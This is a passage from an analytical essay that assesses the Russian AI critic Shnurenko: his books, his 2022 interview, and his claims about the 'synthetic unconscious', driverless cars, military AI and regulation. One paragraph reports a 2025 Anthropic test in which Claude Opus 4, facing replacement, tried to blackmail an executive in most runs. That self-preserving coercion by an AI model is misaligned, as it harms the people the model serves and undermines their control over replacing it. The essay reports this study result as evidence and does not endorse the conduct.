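Popov translated all four Bulgarian editions. The first three belong to a series called Katechon, a New Testament word for the force that holds back the Antichrist, and *The Demon Within* is number 21. The series list printed in Shnurenko's book is a strange mixture of respected historians and social scientists such as William McNeill and Immanuel Wallerstein, the psychiatrist Anna Lembke on dopamine, the Russian nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin, Daniel Estulin on the Tavistock Institute (a British research body at the centre of many conspiracy theories), and G. Edward Griffin's book on the supposed plot behind the US Federal Reserve. Number 1 is by Klaus Schwab, one of the technocrats Shnurenko attacks, so inclusion in the series is weak evidence of an author's politics. Judging by the list, the publisher was probably selling *The Demon Within*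 to people interested in hidden power at least as much as to those interested in computers.

No independent reviews, sales figures or print runs have been found for any of these books. Iztok-Zapad's shop pages for *The Hacked Man*, *To Kill Leviathan* and *Epstein Archipelago* have no customer reviews, but this is weak evidence of low demand, since readers often post their opinions elsewhere. The best sign of demand, though indirect, is that after three translations of some 400 pages each, the publisher took a fourth book that Shnurenko had written specially for it. It would have been unlikely to do so if the first three had sold very badly.

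## The YouTube channel, the 2022 interview and other appearances

Shnurenko has a YouTube channel, AntiTuring (АнтиТьюринг), and a Telegram channel, Land of the Free (Земля свободных). It is unclear when he started either, what formats he uses, how many people follow him or whether he still posts. An old subscriber count would be a poor guide to his current YouTube audience, because the Russian authorities have slowed YouTube since the summer of 2024 and many subscribers in Russia may have stopped watching.

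*The Demon Within* helps explain the name AntiTuring, which Shnurenko also gives to a two-page section in the long chapter that ends with Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Someone who believes that cognition requires consciousness would reject this replacement, because a machine could win the game without experiencing anything.

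Machines have since passed the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was told to play a particular character, picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. Shnurenko therefore can't point to machines failing the test, but the result doesn't refute him, because he rejects the test itself.

His Bulgarian publisher, Iztok-Zapad, calls him a "regular contributor to major analytical platforms" and a "globally influential lecturer", but names no platform, programme or date. No dated guest appearances from 2025 or 2026 were found. Some may well have been missed, since online talk shows are hard to search, but there is no evidence on record that he contributes regularly.

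### The synthetic unconscious

A. G. Gorbacheva recorded an interview with Shnurenko on 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the journal *chelovek.ru* printed it in issue 17 (pp. 252–262). It is his only appearance with a firm date.

In the interview Shnurenko talks about a "synthetic unconscious", a machine-made replacement for the shared part of mental life that people don't reflect on. People do most things without thinking them over, such as choosing words, finding their way home and sensing what the neighbours would disapprove of. They learn most of this from their family, language and culture. Shnurenko thinks social networks, devices and virtual worlds are taking over that role. The closest familiar idea is Carl Jung's collective unconscious, which is also shared, but Jung thought people inherit it, so no company could build or own it.

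The idea fits with his "hacked human", the person whose choices digital systems steer. The synthetic unconscious would be what a great many hacked humans have in common. There is an early hint of it in the 2020 introduction to *The Demon Within*, where one of Shnurenko's invented professors says that people can no longer remember phone numbers, because a number vanishes from the head as soon as it enters the phone. (The upper classes, the professor adds, can hire a professional memory.)

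Some research supports a mild version of this. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers for a 2020 paper and found that those who had relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and the heavier users had declined more, but the sample was tiny and other differences between the drivers could explain the result. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed a large collection of academic talks on YouTube and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in speech after its release. This is closer to a shared unconscious, since presumably few of the speakers chose to talk more like a chatbot.

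People can pick up a word without losing their inner life, though. The word "shared" is also a problem for Shnurenko, because social networks show each user a different feed. Two people on the same bus may have less in common than two people who watched the same television channel in 1975. He could answer that they share the rules that rank the posts, even if they see different posts, but then he would need to explain how those rules give them the same assumptions or fears.

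### People merged with algorithms

Shnurenko repeats in the interview that strong AI is impossible. He considers the real danger to be people who have merged with algorithms.

"Merged" could mean several things. In the 2020 introduction, Shnurenko asks whether people must join the computer in a single cybernetic system, as Elon Musk proposes, and become an appendage of a superintelligent machine. Literal merging of this kind is very rare, so any danger from it would be small so far. Musk's company Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials of a brain implant that lets people with paralysis control a computer.

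The claim is much stronger if it covers officials who do what a program tells them. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system to choose which applications for childcare benefit to examine, and for a time one of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded the money back, often ruining them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The program was far below human intelligence, and it did harm because people with legal powers acted on its output and wouldn't listen to the parents. (They were also applying a harsh law, so the algorithm is only part of the explanation.)

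This is probably Shnurenko's best point about AI risk. It doesn't depend on his philosophy, so someone who expects strong AI next year can fully agree with it.

Shnurenko is wrong to treat the impossibility of strong AI as a reason to worry less about the machines themselves. What a system can do to people depends on its abilities and its access, whether or not it is conscious. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models worked as email agents at an invented company. In one version, Claude Opus 4 had information that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in a real office. But the model did this without a human merged into it, a case Shnurenko's account doesn't allow for.

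### Common sense and driverless cars

Shnurenko also says that machines lack common sense, a standard criticism at the time of the interview in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. HellaSwag, a benchmark, tests common sense by having a system read the start of an everyday scene and pick the most plausible of four continuations. People score about 95.6%, and GPT-4 scored 95.3% in March 2023. Multiple-choice questions are an easy test of common sense, and some of them may have leaked into the training data. But models now also handle open-ended requests full of unstated assumptions, so his remark is out of date as a general statement about machines.

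Driverless cars, which he also discusses, are a harder test because they keep meeting situations on the street that nobody wrote down. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026. It reports that by September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo has an interest in that figure, but it publishes the underlying crash data, and a slightly different counting method would not remove such a large gap.

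The cars still make mistakes that most human drivers wouldn't. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses with their lights flashing. The same month a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and added to the jams. A critic could fairly say that the cars lacked common sense in both cases, but they were still much safer overall than human drivers, so driving safely evidently takes less common sense than critics used to think.

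### Did military uses lead?

Shnurenko forecast that military uses of AI would lead. He had warned in 2020 that "smart things" would kill people in the next war. He gave the interview during a war in which both sides went on to use AI in drones, and those drones are the best evidence for his forecast. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. It does so mainly because the drone no longer needs a radio link that the enemy can jam.

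If "lead" means that armies would drive the technology, though, the forecast has failed. The most important development after March 2022 was a consumer chatbot. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely data centres, while the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. The two figures don't cover the same things, and the Pentagon's may leave out secret programmes, but the companies' figure is about thirty times larger, so it would still be well ahead even if the estimates were far off. Armies have mostly been customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for models that these companies had developed largely for civilian users.

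### Do most Russians trust AI?

Shnurenko says that most Russians trust AI. The closest figure to his claim is in the Russian government's revised national AI strategy of February 2024, which puts public trust in AI at 55% in 2022 and sets a target of at least 80% by 2030. If the 55% figure is accurate, a small majority did trust AI in 2022, when he was speaking.

A newer survey looks less favourable to him at first, because supporters of AI easily outnumber opponents, but the supporters are not a majority. HSE University in Moscow reported in November 2026 that 41% of Russians say AI has a positive impact and 11% a negative one, while the remaining 48% gave neither answer. The OMI research agency questioned 6,452 adults online for the survey between 4 and 27 August 2026.

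The survey, however, asked about AI's impact rather than trust in it. Someone might think AI is good for the economy but not let it read her X-ray, or use it to plan her holidays but think it is bad for the country. An online survey also misses people who are not online, who are probably less keen on AI. The result doesn't contradict what he said in 2022, but it does suggest that a large part of the public is undecided, which is less alarming than if the whole country believed in AI.

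Shnurenko complains that Russian decision-makers see AI only as a computer-security problem. This makes more sense if he is talking about risk, because it can't be right as a description of their whole attitude to AI. Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and the state has had a strategy for developing the technology since 2019. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) compared national AI strategies and found that post-Soviet and East Asian countries prioritize development, with heavy state involvement. A government can be enthusiastic about AI and still think only of hackers and leaks when it considers what could go wrong. Nobody would then be responsible for dealing with the harm that most concerns Shnurenko, which is to people's minds and habits.

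### Facebook's experiments and the citation databases

Shnurenko brings up Facebook's 2012 work on emotional contagion, which Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published in 2014. Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Facebook hid posts at random from control groups. The researchers then used a program to count the emotional words in what the users wrote.

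Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote about seven fewer negative words and six more positive words per 10,000, an even smaller change than among users who saw fewer positive posts. The largest standardised effect was 0.02, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. Counting words is also a crude way to measure feelings, because the program can count "not happy" as positive.

The study does support Shnurenko's point that Facebook tried to alter people's moods without asking them, and the journal that published it later printed an expression of concern about consent. Small effects can also add up across a big platform. In a separate experiment on 61 million American users, Facebook showed most of them a reminder to vote on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, with pictures of friends who had said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated that this led about 340,000 more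 people to vote. A platform might therefore tip a close election while having almost no effect on any particular person. This is a good reason to regulate the platform, but it does little to justify calling its users hacked.

He also comments on who controls Scopus and Web of Science, the two databases that universities around the world use to count publications and citations. Both belong to private companies. Elsevier, part of the London-based group RELX, owns Scopus, and Web of Science belongs to Clarivate, a former Thomson Reuters business that investment firms from Canada and Hong Kong bought in 2016. But a Russian had good reason to worry about foreign control that week, because Clarivate had announced on 11 March 2022 that it was ending its business in Russia. Three days after the interview, the Russian government suspended its rules requiring researchers to publish in journals that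 the two databases index.

### European rules, "theatre" and bans

Although Shnurenko attacks global elites, he praises Europe's data rules, the most important of which is the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018. One article bears directly on his fear of people merged with algorithms. It gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision seriously affects them. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having an employee routinely approve the algorithm's decisions. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it.

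The contrast he draws with Russia also has some support. HKUST found that EU countries' strategies put the most weight on control, while post-Soviet ones favour development. But governments don't always follow their strategies. In November 2025, for instance, the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the data rules he admires.

He dismisses conferences on AI ethics as "theatre". A good example is "The Beginning of Trust", a forum held in Moscow five months earlier, where large Russian companies, including Sber and Yandex, signed a voluntary code of AI ethics. Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime (2022) make a scholarly version of the same criticism in *The Limitation of Ethics-Based Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a case study of Russia.

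Europe shows both that he has a point and that he overstates it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines in 2019, and had the task of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group removed the phrase, and Metzinger publicly called the result "ethics washing". Yet the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some of what he had wanted to rule out, such as social scoring, and it refers to the group's principles. Talk that looked like theatre in 2019 had turned into law five years later. (The Act exempts military uses, so it doesn't touch the ones Shnurenko expected to lead.)

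Shnurenko himself wants bans like the one on human cloning. He was already frightened of AI in 2020, when he hoped people would use it for everyone's good. The two positions are compatible, since a country can ban some uses and encourage others, but his emphasis has moved from teaching people to use AI well to stopping parts of it.

Cloning is a partly encouraging precedent because nobody is known to have cloned a person, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. There is no worldwide ban. Russia passed a temporary ban in 2002 and later extended it, the Council of Europe has a protocol that binds the states that ratified it, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States has no federal ban. These patchy rules have probably been enough because hardly anyone wants a cloned baby enough to risk the miscarriages and deformities that cloning causes in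 animals. Companies and armies, however, want AI very much, and they can copy a finished model in minutes.

Sergei Kuznetsov, who heads the department of data analysis and AI at HSE's computer science faculty, told the Russian state outlet RT in October 2026 that the threats from AI are real but that effective international control would be extremely hard to set up. That seems right for AI in general, but a ban is more likely to succeed if it covers something narrow that inspectors can recognise, like social scoring by a government office, or something that needs equipment too large to hide, like training the biggest models.
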